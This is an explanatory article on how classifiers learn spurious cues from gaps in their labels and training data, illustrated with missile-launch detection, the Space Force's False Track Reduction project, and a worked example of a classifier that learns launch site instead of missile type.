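# How classifiers learn the wrong cues from gaps in their labels and training data, with missile-launch detection as the example

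## What a classifier is meant to learn and what its training asks for

In machine learning, a classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, as an e-mail filter sorts messages into spam and ordinary mail. Developers gather examples labelled with the right answers, and a learning algorithm finds a rule that reproduces those answers. That rule may have little to do with what the developers wanted. If grass appears in nearly every photograph of a cow but few of the others, a rule that detects grass will sort the photographs about as well as a rule that detects cows. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the problem, lists backgrounds, textures and secondary objects among the features that mislead models in this way.

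The same thing could happen in missile-launch detection, where the stakes are higher. Sensors record the heat and motion of objects leaving the ground, and the people monitoring these records want to know whether a missile has been launched, what kind it is, and whether it is part of an attack. Developers could train a classifier to answer these questions using records of past missile and space launches. If most of those launches came from a few sites, the classifier could learn to identify launches by their site, and it would then misclassify a familiar missile launched from an unfamiliar one.

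### Training and the held-out test

Each training example is a pair: an input $x_i$ (a photograph, a sensor recording) and a label $y_i$, the answer that goes with it. The developer also chooses a loss function $\ell$, which turns the mismatch between the model's output and the label into a number, small when the two agree and large when they do not. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss:

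$$\hat{f}=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing, from the family $\mathcal{F}$ of models the developer allows, the model $f$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ examples. In practice the algorithm only gets near the minimum. Every example has the same weight in the average, so a kind of case that makes up one example in a thousand has a thousandth of the total weight. No term in the formula refers to how the model arrives at its answers.

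To check a classifier, developers usually split their data at random before training, fit the model on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest, the held-out test set. Both parts then come from the same distribution, and statisticians call the test examples independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. The test is good at catching a model that has only memorised its training examples. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a pass as a kind of contract that covers average performance on future data from the training distribution, but not on data from anywhere else.

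A toy case shows how much the contract leaves out. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on held-out pictures, which had the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and class, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing. It had learned position. The random split had copied the arrangement into both halves of the data, and the same will happen with any cue that holds throughout a source: a model that uses the cue and a model that uses the shape get the same score, however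 many held-out pictures the tester adds. (A convolutional network, whose design keeps it from using position in this way, would have avoided this particular shortcut. The data did not decide the matter.)

This problem also occurs outside toy examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained working systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records several times each, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes the starting values. The resulting models had equivalent held-out scores but behaved differently when tested under other conditions. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that, without further assumptions, held-out accuracy on the training source is not a reliable way to choose a model for use elsewhere. It also warns that a model in this situation may do well on new data by accident.

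### Cues, shortcuts and groups

The *intended property* is what the developer wants the classifier to detect, such as the shape in the toy case or the animal in the photographs. A *spurious cue* is an input feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has no tie to the intended property, so the correlation may not hold in other data. A decision rule that relies on such a cue is a *shortcut*. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use. Shortcuts fail when this shift breaks the correlation between cue and label.

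An average can hide all of this. Take an invented test set of 1,000 photographs: 490 cows on grass, 490 camels on sand, 10 cows on sand and 10 camels on grass. A model that looks only at the ground gets 980 of them right, an accuracy of 98%, and gets every cow on sand wrong. To see the failure one has to score the photographs by *group*, where a group is all the examples that share a label and a value of the spurious cue. Here there are four. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, which in this case is zero. Ye and colleagues write the corresponding loss as

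$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wg}}(f)=\max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\mid g\big]$$

that is, work out the expected loss within each group $g$ and keep the largest. The catch is that somebody must already suspect the cue in order to draw up the groups. There must also be something in them. Among launches, one group would be missiles launched from an unusual place, and if the records contain no such launch, the group has no accuracy to measure.

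### Two gaps

Sometimes the label records something other than what the developer wants, which is called a *specification gap*. In a well-known case, health systems used a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs who should get extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health* (2019) reports that the algorithm predicted what patients would cost, which is a poor measure of illness when some patients have less access to care. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5.

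This can happen even if every cost figure is correct, and a held-out test would not reveal it, because the test would also compare the predictions with costs. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) makes the same point about hiring. A firm would like to predict "employee quality", which nobody can measure directly, so its engineers train the model on a substitute. When the firm later checks the model for fairness on held-out data, any bias in the substitute also affects the check. Only some of these gaps can be closed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) contrasts health needs, which doctors could assess in detail if not for practical obstacles, with true criminal behaviour, which nobody can observe and for which re-arrest is often used instead. Even when people assign labels by eye, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats each label as a measurement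 that reflects the labeller's cognition, context and social setting as well as the hidden property.

In a *data gap*, the labels are right but the most informative cases are missing or rare. Every photograph labeled "cow" in the collection shows a cow, but very few show one on sand, and those are the photographs that would separate the animal from the ground. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes cues that come from the world from cues that come from the sampling, with bird photographs as its example. Waterbirds appear on water more often than land birds do, whereas a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of collection. More careful sampling would remove the signature, but even a perfectly representative sample would show most waterbirds on water. To break that link, someone has to look for the exceptions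 and include more of them than occur in nature.

The two gaps are easy to confuse, because in both cases the model scores well and is wrong. To tell them apart, suppose the same labelling procedure covered every input that could ever occur, and a model matched all of those labels. A model that predicted cost perfectly would still fail a hospital that is looking for its sickest patients, so the fault there lies in the specification. The cow and camel classifier would then do all that anyone wanted, so its fault lay in the data. The training objective can also create a specification gap. If the developer cares about cows on sand far more than their 1% share of the photographs would suggest, average loss is the wrong thing to minimise. A set of launch records might have both faults, with labels copied from official announcements, which record what a government announced rather than what happened,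 and no example of an actual attack.

More data of the same kind closes neither gap. A model trained on ten times as many cost records still learns to predict cost, only more accurately. Ten times as many photographs from the invented source contain 100 cows on sand among 10,000, and a model that relies on the ground still scores 98%. The extra exceptions help, since a tester can count errors on them and a flexible model has more to learn from, but they make up the same share of the average. If the source has no cows on sand, a larger sample from it won't have any either. Geirhos and colleagues observed in 2020 that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when developers enlarge a dataset by orders of magnitude.

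The problem is harder when the cue carries information that the rest of the input lacks. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The doctor who drew the mark may have known things that the photograph does not show. If so, the most accurate possible model on that source has to use the ink, and a developer who selects for held-out accuracy selects for the shortcut. In the stars and moons example, shape alone would have been enough, but the training data did not rule out position. Explaining why training so often settles on the cue even in cases like that requires theory.

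### Clever Hans and the names of the problem

A famous example of a learned shortcut is Hans, a horse that the German schoolmaster Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof and seemed to read, spell and know the calendar. *Clever Hans*, published in 1907, describes the psychologist Oskar Pfungst's tests of the horse. When Pfungst showed it number cards, Hans got 8% of 49 answers right if nobody present could see the card, and 98% of 42 if the questioner knew the number, so it was getting the answers from people. Pfungst then tried fitting the horse with blinders, but it strained to see round them, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could say whether it had succeeded. Anyone who counted those trials as blind ones, as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans needed no visual sign. Pfungst got a clear answer only when he used larger blinders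 and removed the cue completely. Hans got 2 of 35 answers right with the questioner out of sight, and 89% of 56 with the questioner in view. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without meaning to when the taps reached the right number.

Machine-learning researchers borrowed the horse's name for models that rely on unintended cues, but they also use other terms. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues proposed "shortcut learning" as a common term for work previously described by names such as dataset bias, learning under covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect. They defined a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. Their term did not replace the others, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) still uses several in its title.

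The term "spurious correlation" comes from statistics, where it means a correlation between two things when neither causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Their correlation is spurious because both depend on the moon, but a forecaster could still predict tides from brightness fairly well. Machine-learning researchers usually use the term more loosely. In a first round of 65 papers, Bell and Wang found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, did not generalise to new data, was not one a human would use, or did harm.

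Ye and colleagues formally define a spurious correlation as an association between a class and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of that class. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects to this definition, which comes from an earlier version of the survey, because a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious. The objection seems right for data gaps. If every cow in the collection stands on grass, then grass predicts "cow" without error there, and that is the worst case because the collection contains no counterexample.

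A model that relies on the launch site meets two of the standards that Bell and Wang describe, because a human analyst might well use the site and it is surely relevant to guessing what was launched. But the model fails the standard of generalisation as soon as a mobile launcher moves somewhere new. Whether the site is a spurious cue depends on whether the operator wants to know what usually flies from there or what is flying now.

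## Classifiers trained on launch data: what the public record shows

Crews who watch for missile launches may have only minutes to work out what is flying. Most public information about their work comes from the United States, whose armed forces have published a fair amount about the sensors and much less about the software. A warning goes through five steps. Sensors detect heat, software links the detections into a moving object, operators or software decide whether the object is a real missile, they identify its type, and the crew reports it. A learned classifier could do the third or fourth step.

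### From a hot spot to a report

Infrared satellites are usually the first to detect a launch, because rocket exhaust is very hot. The main American ones make up the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). A Department of Defense fact sheet (2023) describes two sensors, one that scans the earth continuously and one that points at areas of interest and revisits them quickly. The satellites process some of the signal on board and send down both the events they detect and the raw data. According to *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a reference page from the think tank CSIS, thousands of these events each year are unrelated to missiles, including explosions, fires and plane crashes.

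On the ground, software joins detections that seem to come from the same object, such as a hot spot that appears slightly further along in each successive image. The joined series is called a *track*, and a *false track* is one that no missile caused. Somebody then has to decide whether the track is real and, if so, what kind of missile made it. To identify the type of missile, analysts can use known signatures. According to CSIS, the National Air and Space Intelligence Center keeps a catalogue of the infrared and electromagnetic signatures of aircraft, missiles and other military hardware. A missile that no sensor has yet observed would presumably be missing from it.

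The BBC's *'Sparring in space'* describes a drill at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado in which one crew member shouted a two-word report, "Launch Iran", and the others repeated it. The crew names the launch location at once because whoever is in danger needs to know it. This makes it awkward for a developer to withhold location from a classifier, since the same system still has to report it.

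The procedure has more checks at higher levels. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, explain that the system raises an alert automatically when the data cross preset thresholds, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. In the United States, at least two independent sensor systems must detect the threat, typically a satellite and then a radar. A Nautilus Institute essay on US Strategic Command's procedures calls this dual phenomenology. Requiring two systems protects well against false alarms but less well against misses, since a launch that one system fails to recognise may raise no alert. The protection would also be weaker if both systems used classifiers trained on the same past launches, because an unfamiliar launch site could then mislead both.

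A background paper by SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes most of this software as rule-based. Developers wrote the rules it uses to identify a launch and a trajectory, and human operators validate the result. Such rules are predictable, but someone has to keep updating them as conditions change.

### False alarms before machine learning

Neither of the two best-known false alarms in launch warning involved a learned model. In one, on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against dark space. That night they picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the warning as a false alarm because he thought it unlikely that anyone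 would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and because ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

The Soviet engineers had used infrared brightness as a stand-in for rocket exhaust, but clouds were bright enough to set off the system too. The effect is much like that of a shortcut learned from data, though no training set taught this system to go by brightness. Engineers who can read a rule have a better chance of finding the fault in it. Petrov relied on the size of the supposed attack, which is not available to a classifier that judges tracks one at a time.

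On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. It was larger than the rockets that usually flew from there, and to Russian radar crews it seemed to fly like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin before the Russians concluded that the rocket was no threat, though accounts differ on how seriously they took it. Launch records rarely contain cases like this one, in which a harmless rocket flies like a missile. The incident is not evidence about learned classifiers, however, because the radar correctly detected a real object and people misread it.

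### False Track Reduction

The best-documented attempt to put a learned classifier into this process is a US Space Force project called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. Sodders (2023) describes it in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, written for the command that buys the Space Force's equipment. Personnel there track more than 6,500 potential missile events each month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Anita McCorvey and her team proposed training software on operational logs to sort real tracks from false ones. The idea won $3 million in an internal competition, and the project's total budget was $5.4 million.

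The algorithms analyse dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, and label the track real or false as the data come in. Sodders reports that in a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the method could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding any real event. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, adds that the reduction applies to tracks from the SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit, and that the contractor Northrop Grumman developed the algorithms.

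At the stated ratio, an 80% cut would leave operators with 240 false alarms per real event instead of 1,200. That would help them greatly, but almost all of their work would still be dismissing false alarms. The ratio also makes ordinary accuracy useless as a measure. A program that labeled every track a false alarm would be right 1,200 times out of 1,201, or 99.9% of the time, and would miss every missile. Those misses barely affect average loss unless the developers weight them more heavily, so the project deserves credit for reporting the two kinds of error separately in its announcement.

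Public descriptions disagree about what happens to a track that the software judges false. The Space Force says operators will see fewer false events. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET that the system would present a doubtful track to the operator, who would decide. If operators still see every track, a wrong label takes up some of their attention and perhaps causes a delay. If they see only what passes the filter, they never see a real missile that the software has labelled false. The software saves labour only if people stop examining some tracks closely, so the two descriptions are hard to reconcile fully. Perhaps it hides the clearest cases and flags the rest.

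The Space Force names three features, and location is not one of them. It could be among the dozens of others, since every track has a starting point. Leaving out the coordinates might not remove the information. A geosynchronous satellite stays over roughly the same part of the earth, so it sees each launch site from much the same angle every time, and a missile's apparent motion could partly reveal where it started. The published description doesn't show whether the classifier uses any of this.

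### How much zero discarded events can prove

The strength of the claim "without discarding any" depends on how many real events the study contained, but Sodders gives only the total number of tracks. If the study had the same mix as daily operations, its 100,000 tracks included about 83 real events (100,000/1,201).

Let $p$ be the true rate at which the software would discard real events in the long run. If the events are independent, the chance of seeing no misses among 83 is $(1-p)^{83}$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

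$$(1-p)^{83}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/83}\approx 0.035$$

A common shortcut for the same calculation, dividing three by the number of events, gives 3.6%. So a classifier that misses one real missile in 28 could, with a little luck, still have missed none in this study. At about five real events a month, it would miss about two a year. The 80% figure is much more reliable because it is based on nearly all of the 100,000 tracks, and random error could shift it by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

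The assumed 83 may well be too low. The Space Force's figures imply about five real events a month, whereas Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, before the third geosynchronous SBIRS satellite was in orbit, that the sensors tracked over 300 missile events in a typical year, or about 25 a month. Aviation Week's *Spacecom* quotes the head of US Space Command as saying that the military had tracked more than 11,000 launches since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, which comes to hundreds a month. "Real event" in the False Track Reduction figures must therefore mean something narrower than every launch, or else the ratio describes an unusually quiet period. The team could also have collected real tracks from many years to give the algorithm more to learn from. The bound shrinks quickly as the number of real events rises:

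| Real events, none discarded | Highest miss rate compatible with that (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 83 | 3.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These bounds are all optimistic because they treat each launch as independent. A dozen missiles of one type fired from one area on one night closely resemble each other, so a classifier that recognises the first will probably recognise the rest, and the dozen may provide little more evidence than a single launch. The bounds also assume that the developers kept the test tracks out of training and fixed the cut-off between "real" and "false" beforehand. If they adjusted the cut-off until the study showed no misses, that result was guaranteed and is not evidence about future launches. The announcement leaves both points open.

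More real events of the familiar kind would not show how often the classifier misses missiles launched from unusual places, which is the question that matters most here. Suppose that five of the 83 were such launches. Zero misses among five is consistent with a miss rate of up to 45% in that group. If there were none, the study puts no limit on that rate. The overall bound applies only to future launches drawn from the same mix, a condition that D'Amour and colleagues describe for any held-out test, and an enemy can change the mix by moving a launcher.

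### Whether the software entered service

The Space Force planned to accept the software by the second quarter of its 2025 fiscal year, which ended in March 2025. Nobody appears to have publicly announced that it did. Space Systems Command accepted an addition to SBIRS on April 25, 2025, but it was a set of mobile ground stations. On September 23, 2025, an operational squadron at Buckley accepted new software for processing missile-warning data, part of a ground system called FORGE. Neither Space Operations Command's announcement nor Space Systems Command's mentions False Track Reduction or machine learning.

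SciTec, which developed that software, says more in a press release, where it states that it uses AI and machine learning to process streams of sensor data in real time. That could mean many things besides judging whether a track is real. *Space System Command Celebrates Five Year Anniversary* (Sodders, August 2026) reviews the command's achievements, including SBIRS, but doesn't mention the 2022 competition winner. The omission is weak evidence about what happened to the project, because an anniversary article can easily leave out a small software project. The project may be in use under another name, may have become part of FORGE, or may have ended.

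### What launch records contain

Developers have more real examples of launches than they did a few years ago. Older records are mostly of missile tests and space launches, which tend to happen one at a time and from established sites, but wars have since added to them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* says launches are typically single events, but notes increasing numbers since January 2020, when Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq. In October 2024, a crew at Buckley helped track and report nearly 200 Iranian missiles, according to the U.S. Space Force. More followed in the Iran war of 2026. *No one can hear you screen* (Combs, 2026) reports that the head of US Space Command described the missile-warning satellites as effective in that war.

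These additions are mostly launches of shorter-range missiles in two regional wars, so a classifier trained on them learns a lot about the weapons and launch areas of those wars. It might learn that salvos come from Iran and single launches come from test ranges, which is true of the archive but might not hold in the next conflict. The records contain no nuclear attack and no data on missiles that have not yet flown.

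The sensors are changing as well. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reports that the Space Force has retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, the predecessor of SBIRS. The Space Force's next satellites are meant to detect faster and dimmer missiles. Stengel told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, which is part of his argument for machine learning. The new sensors also create a distribution shift, because they will produce kinds of false tracks that are missing from an old archive because the older sensors were too weak to detect them.

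Simulation can supply some of the missing data. For his master's thesis, *On the Classification of Intermediate Range Missiles During Launch*, Eckert (2020) tried to identify missiles fast enough for use during an engagement. He simulated the telemetry, added noise from standard radar equations and smoothed the result with a filter. He then compared a neural network with a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between classes. The support vector machine identified 100% of the test set correctly.

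The test flights came from the same simulation as the training flights. A perfect score therefore shows that the method can distinguish the simulated missile types under the simulated noise, but not whether real missiles differ in the same way. Eckert also notes that the support vector machine guarantees a global optimum. The guarantee means only that the algorithm will find the best solution to the training problem, which may not match reality. If the simulation gives every missile of one type a slightly wrong acceleration, the classifier may learn to identify that type by the error.

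### The dispute over missing data

People disagree about whether such gaps should keep machine learning out of nuclear warning. In the essay *Prove It Before You Use It*, US Navy officer Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) argue for caution. Because launches are infrequent, they expect developers to rely on simulated data. The simulations will depend on fallible intelligence about foreign missiles, and there may be too few real launches to expose the mistakes. A model overtrained on known Russian and Chinese weapons could then misclassify a new North Korean one.

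Falcone and colleagues also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Attacks almost never happen, so a system that reports "no attack" is right day after day even if it could not detect a real one, and its operators come to think it more reliable than it is. The bias is worse when operators get a verdict and cannot inspect the radar data behind it. The errors would reach a president with little time to decide. Falcone and colleagues put the planning window at 30 minutes, including at least five for the launch sequence itself. They propose changing the policy so that a president can order a delayed response and cancel it if the warning proves false.

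The premise that launches are infrequent looks weaker after thousands of them in Ukraine, but most of those were not the long-range missiles that threaten the United States. The misread North Korean missile is a hypothetical example, with no measurement of how often such an error would occur. The concern about trust is troubling even without new measurements, because people can learn almost nothing from a long record of correct "no attack" reports about what the system would do in an attack.

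In a 2025 debate reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that wrote the department's policy on autonomous weapons, raised a more basic objection. "What is the training data set that we would use for nuclear war?" he asked, and said that fortunately there isn't one. Self-driving cars learn from abundant data and still crash into parked vehicles. His greatest fear was a system that predicts well in peacetime, gains people's trust and then fails in a crisis unlike anything in its data. SIPRI similarly says that having few real crises to learn from raises the risk of errors in decision support for nuclear command.

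Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, disagreed. A long-range missile arrives in half an hour or less, and each minute spent working out what is happening leaves less time to decide. She argued that if software can recognise patterns, classify objects and determine flight paths faster than people can, the United States should use it to give the decision-maker more time. Neither she nor Scharre wanted software to decide whether to launch.

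Scharre and Mineiro disagree largely because they have different questions in mind. Tests and wartime firings are good training examples for deciding whether a track is a missile at all, because a missile's exhaust is just as hot on a test flight. But there are no positive examples for deciding whether a launch is the start of a nuclear war, and more test data can't supply them. Scharre's objection is decisive against a classifier built for that second task. Most of what Mineiro proposes is for the first task, where the objection is weaker but still has some force, because launches in a nuclear war might come in far greater numbers and from submarines or mobile launchers in places where nobody tests. A filter for false tracks has to handle those launches too.

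McCorvey's team expected the number of tracks to rise with more satellites and more conflicts, and she argued that commanders must get the data quickly and without the false tracks. Stengel told C4ISRNET that the system assists people rather than replacing them, and that developers will add new foreign weapons to the training scenarios as they appear. Retraining fills the gap in the training data for weapons that someone has observed or correctly simulated. It cannot help with the first launch of a missile nobody knew about, or with a known missile launched from an unexpected place if no one thought to include that combination.

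Automation is not always faster or more accurate than a human operator. The DVIDS military profile *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission* says an operator beat an automated task in missile reporting "100% of the time". The profile is written to praise her and doesn't give the number of trials, so it is only weak evidence that existing automation could be improved.

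### A target recogniser that failed from a new angle

Public evidence of an actual failure comes from a related task. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that in 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. The program did well at first, on data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, its accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent" while its confidence stayed at 90%.

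The case shows that a military recogniser's accuracy can collapse under distribution shift while its confidence stays high. A well-calibrated model would be right on nine in ten of the answers it gave with 90% confidence, but this one was right on roughly one in four. A crew that used the confidence figure to decide which outputs to double-check would have missed most of the errors.

The test changed the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all at once, so it does not show that the program had learned a shortcut. The program may have relied on something in the background that was visible only from the side. It may equally have learned the true shape of a missile as seen from the side, which is of little use from above. In that case the training data lacked the overhead view, and no spurious cue was involved. To separate these explanations, the testers would have to change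 one thing at a time, for instance by replacing the background while keeping the same sensor and angle. Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator whom the article cites, attributes this kind of brittleness to data with too much of one vantage point and too little of others.

The story also comes from a general's spoken summary. He did not say how many images were in the test or what score guessing would have produced, so the 25% is best taken as a sign of serious failure, not as a measurement.

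### The request of September 2026

The Pentagon has continued to look for such tools. In September 2026, Military Times reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, had asked companies to propose a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine" by September 24. The engine is meant to combine video, satellite images, radar, other sensor data and classified reports into a current picture of missile and space threats, with results within five seconds of the data arriving and preferably within two. According to the request, existing tools have trouble separating objects that are close together and keeping their models of threats up to date.

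Several of the stated requirements could encourage shortcuts or make them harder to detect. Bidders should demonstrate significant gains in speed and accuracy over existing systems at detecting, characterising and attributing events. Average accuracy can improve while results on rare cases get worse, as in the photographs of cows and camels, so the comparison will depend heavily on which events the evaluators choose. Attribution means saying who is responsible, and the launch site is a natural and often correct clue to that, but a model could easily rely on it too heavily for the other two tasks. The system should also find hidden patterns that human analysis cannot. An analyst who cannot see a pattern unaided will find it hard to judge whether it reflects the missile or a quirk of the archived data.

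The alerts are meant to carry confidence scores and to support workflows with an analyst in the loop, a human supervising, or full automation. Full automation goes further than Stengel's assurance that an operator makes the decision. The steady 90% from Simpson's recogniser is a reason to test the scores on unfamiliar data before any automated step depends on them.

None of these accounts describes a fielded launch classifier that was found to rely on a spurious cue. This is weak evidence that the problem is absent, because it is not publicly clear whether even False Track Reduction has been fielded. SIPRI notes that secrecy severely limits what outsiders can learn about AI in nuclear forces, and a government that found such a fault in its warning system would have good reason to keep it secret.

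## A worked example: a launch classifier that learns the place instead of the missile

This example uses invented numbers to show how a classifier could learn to rely on a launch's location even if every label is correct and the training algorithm works perfectly. The classifier has to distinguish ballistic missiles from space launchers, the rockets that put satellites into orbit. The archive holds 500 examples of each.

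The classifier receives two cues for each launch. The place cue combines the launch site with the direction of flight, and it agrees with the label in 95% of cases because most of the missiles flew from missile ranges and most of the launchers from spaceports. The motion cue is how the rocket accelerates, which imperfectly reflects the type of rocket and agrees with the label in 85% of cases. The two cues err independently, so a launch from an unusual place is no more likely than any other to have misleading motion.

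Both cues have real counterparts. The Space Review's *A space launch vehicle by any other name…* lists heading, flight angle, launch site and propellant among the clues to a rocket's purpose, and notes that the main American space launch sites are far from the country's missile fields. In *Launch Operations for Direct Ascent Trajectory and Re-entry vehicles*, López García (2026) classified simulated missiles, anti-satellite weapons and space launchers by comparing each flight with the most similar ones in a database. Adding acceleration to speed and flight angle improved the results at every altitude. The classes still overlapped around 100 km up, and sensor noise lowered the accuracy further, so it is realistic for a motion cue to be informative but fallible. The 85% figure is not from his thesis.

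### Why the best rule follows place

When the place cue points to a missile, the rocket is a missile in 475 cases and a launcher in 25, which makes the odds 19 to 1. When the motion cue points to a missile, the odds are 425 to 75, or 5.67 to 1. Because the cues err independently, their odds multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{missile})}{P(\text{launcher})}=s_p\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}+s_m\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15}=2.94\,s_p+1.73\,s_m$$

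Here $s_p$ is +1 if place points to a missile and −1 if it points to a launcher, and $s_m$ does the same for motion. The archive holds equal numbers of each class, so the total has no further term. If the total is positive, the best answer is "missile".

The weights 2.94 and 1.73 are *log-odds*. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that this weighting gives the most accurate decision when the cues are independent and their accuracies are known. Training with the usual logarithmic loss would arrive at the same weights because they minimize the average loss on this archive.

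If the cues disagree, the total is 2.94 − 1.73 = 1.21 in favour of the answer indicated by place. The cues should disagree in about 185 of the 1,000 launches, and on average place is right in 142.5 of those and motion in the other 42.5. Following motion in those cases would give 100 fewer correct answers, so the best rule on this archive is to follow place every time.

Motion still affects the model's confidence, which is about 99% when the cues agree and 77% when they don't, but removing the motion cue would not change any of the model's answers. A developer who saw the large weight on motion might wrongly conclude that the classifier takes proper account of it.

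| Group | Launches | Correct if the rule follows place | Correct if the rule follows motion (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile, usual place | 475 | 475 | 404 |
| Missile, unusual place | 25 | 0 | 21 |
| Launcher, usual place | 475 | 475 | 404 |
| Launcher, unusual place | 25 | 0 | 21 |
| All launches | 1,000 | 950 | 850 |

The place rule has an average accuracy of 95% and gets every launch from an unusual place wrong. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives the general form, in which a cue contradicts the label in a fraction $\lambda$ of cases and a predictor that copies the cue has an average accuracy of $1-\lambda$ and a worst-group accuracy of zero. As exceptions become rarer, the average accuracy rises, but the predictor still gets every exception wrong.

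### The same rule in a different world

Now suppose launch habits change after the classifier goes into use. Countries might fly missiles and space launchers from the same sites, or an enemy might move its missiles somewhere unexpected. The rockets accelerate as before, so the motion cue is still right 85% of the time. The classifier keeps the weights it learned from the archive.

| Launches where place agrees with the label | Accuracy, following place | Accuracy, following motion | Average confidence of the trained model |
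|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (the archive) | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 85% | 88% |
| 5% | 5% | 85% | 81% |

The accuracy of the place rule is the share of launches where place agrees with the label. Confidence falls much less than accuracy, because the model computes it from odds that held in the archive. In the 5% world, the model is still 99% confident whenever its two cues agree, but it is right in only 23% of those cases. The target recogniser that General Simpson described also stayed confident as its accuracy collapsed, although the cause may have been different.

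An accuracy of 5% is far worse than guessing, so the place cue still carries a lot of information. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) observes that reversing the answers of a consistently wrong predictor gives a consistently right one. Retraining in the 5% world would do this, changing the place weight from +2.94 to −2.94 and restoring 95% accuracy. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) derives the same sign change for a model with two continuous features. The retrained classifier would still be using a shortcut, and it would fail if launch habits changed back.

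### Repairing the data gap

Weighting the four groups equally in total would remove the shortcut. Each launch from an unusual place would then count 19 times as much as one from a usual place (475/25). In the weighted archive, place agrees with the label half the time, so the weight on place is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The weight on motion stays at 1.73 because motion is equally reliable in every group, and the new rule is 85% accurate in all four.

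On the original archive, however, the repair lowers average accuracy from 95% to 85%, so the repaired classifier would score ten points below the faulty one on a random held-out test. The weighting also works only if the archive contains exceptions. If it had no launches from unusual places, there would be nothing to multiply by 19, and the place weight would be ln(1/0), which is infinite.

Collecting new examples is another way to close the gap. Suppose the developers add $N$ launches, all from unusual places and half of them missiles. Place now agrees with the label in 950 of $1{,}000+N$ launches, and motion becomes the better guide when

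$$\frac{950}{1{,}000+N}<0.85\quad\Rightarrow\quad N\geq 118$$

After 100 additions, the best rule still relies on place and gets every unusual launch wrong. At 118, it switches to motion, and expected accuracy on unusual launches rises from 0% to 85%. Adding 118 launches in the archive's usual mix would leave the rule unchanged, because only about six would come from unusual places. A classifier with many features would probably improve more gradually, but the example shows why it can be a mistake to give up on new data when the first batch makes no difference.

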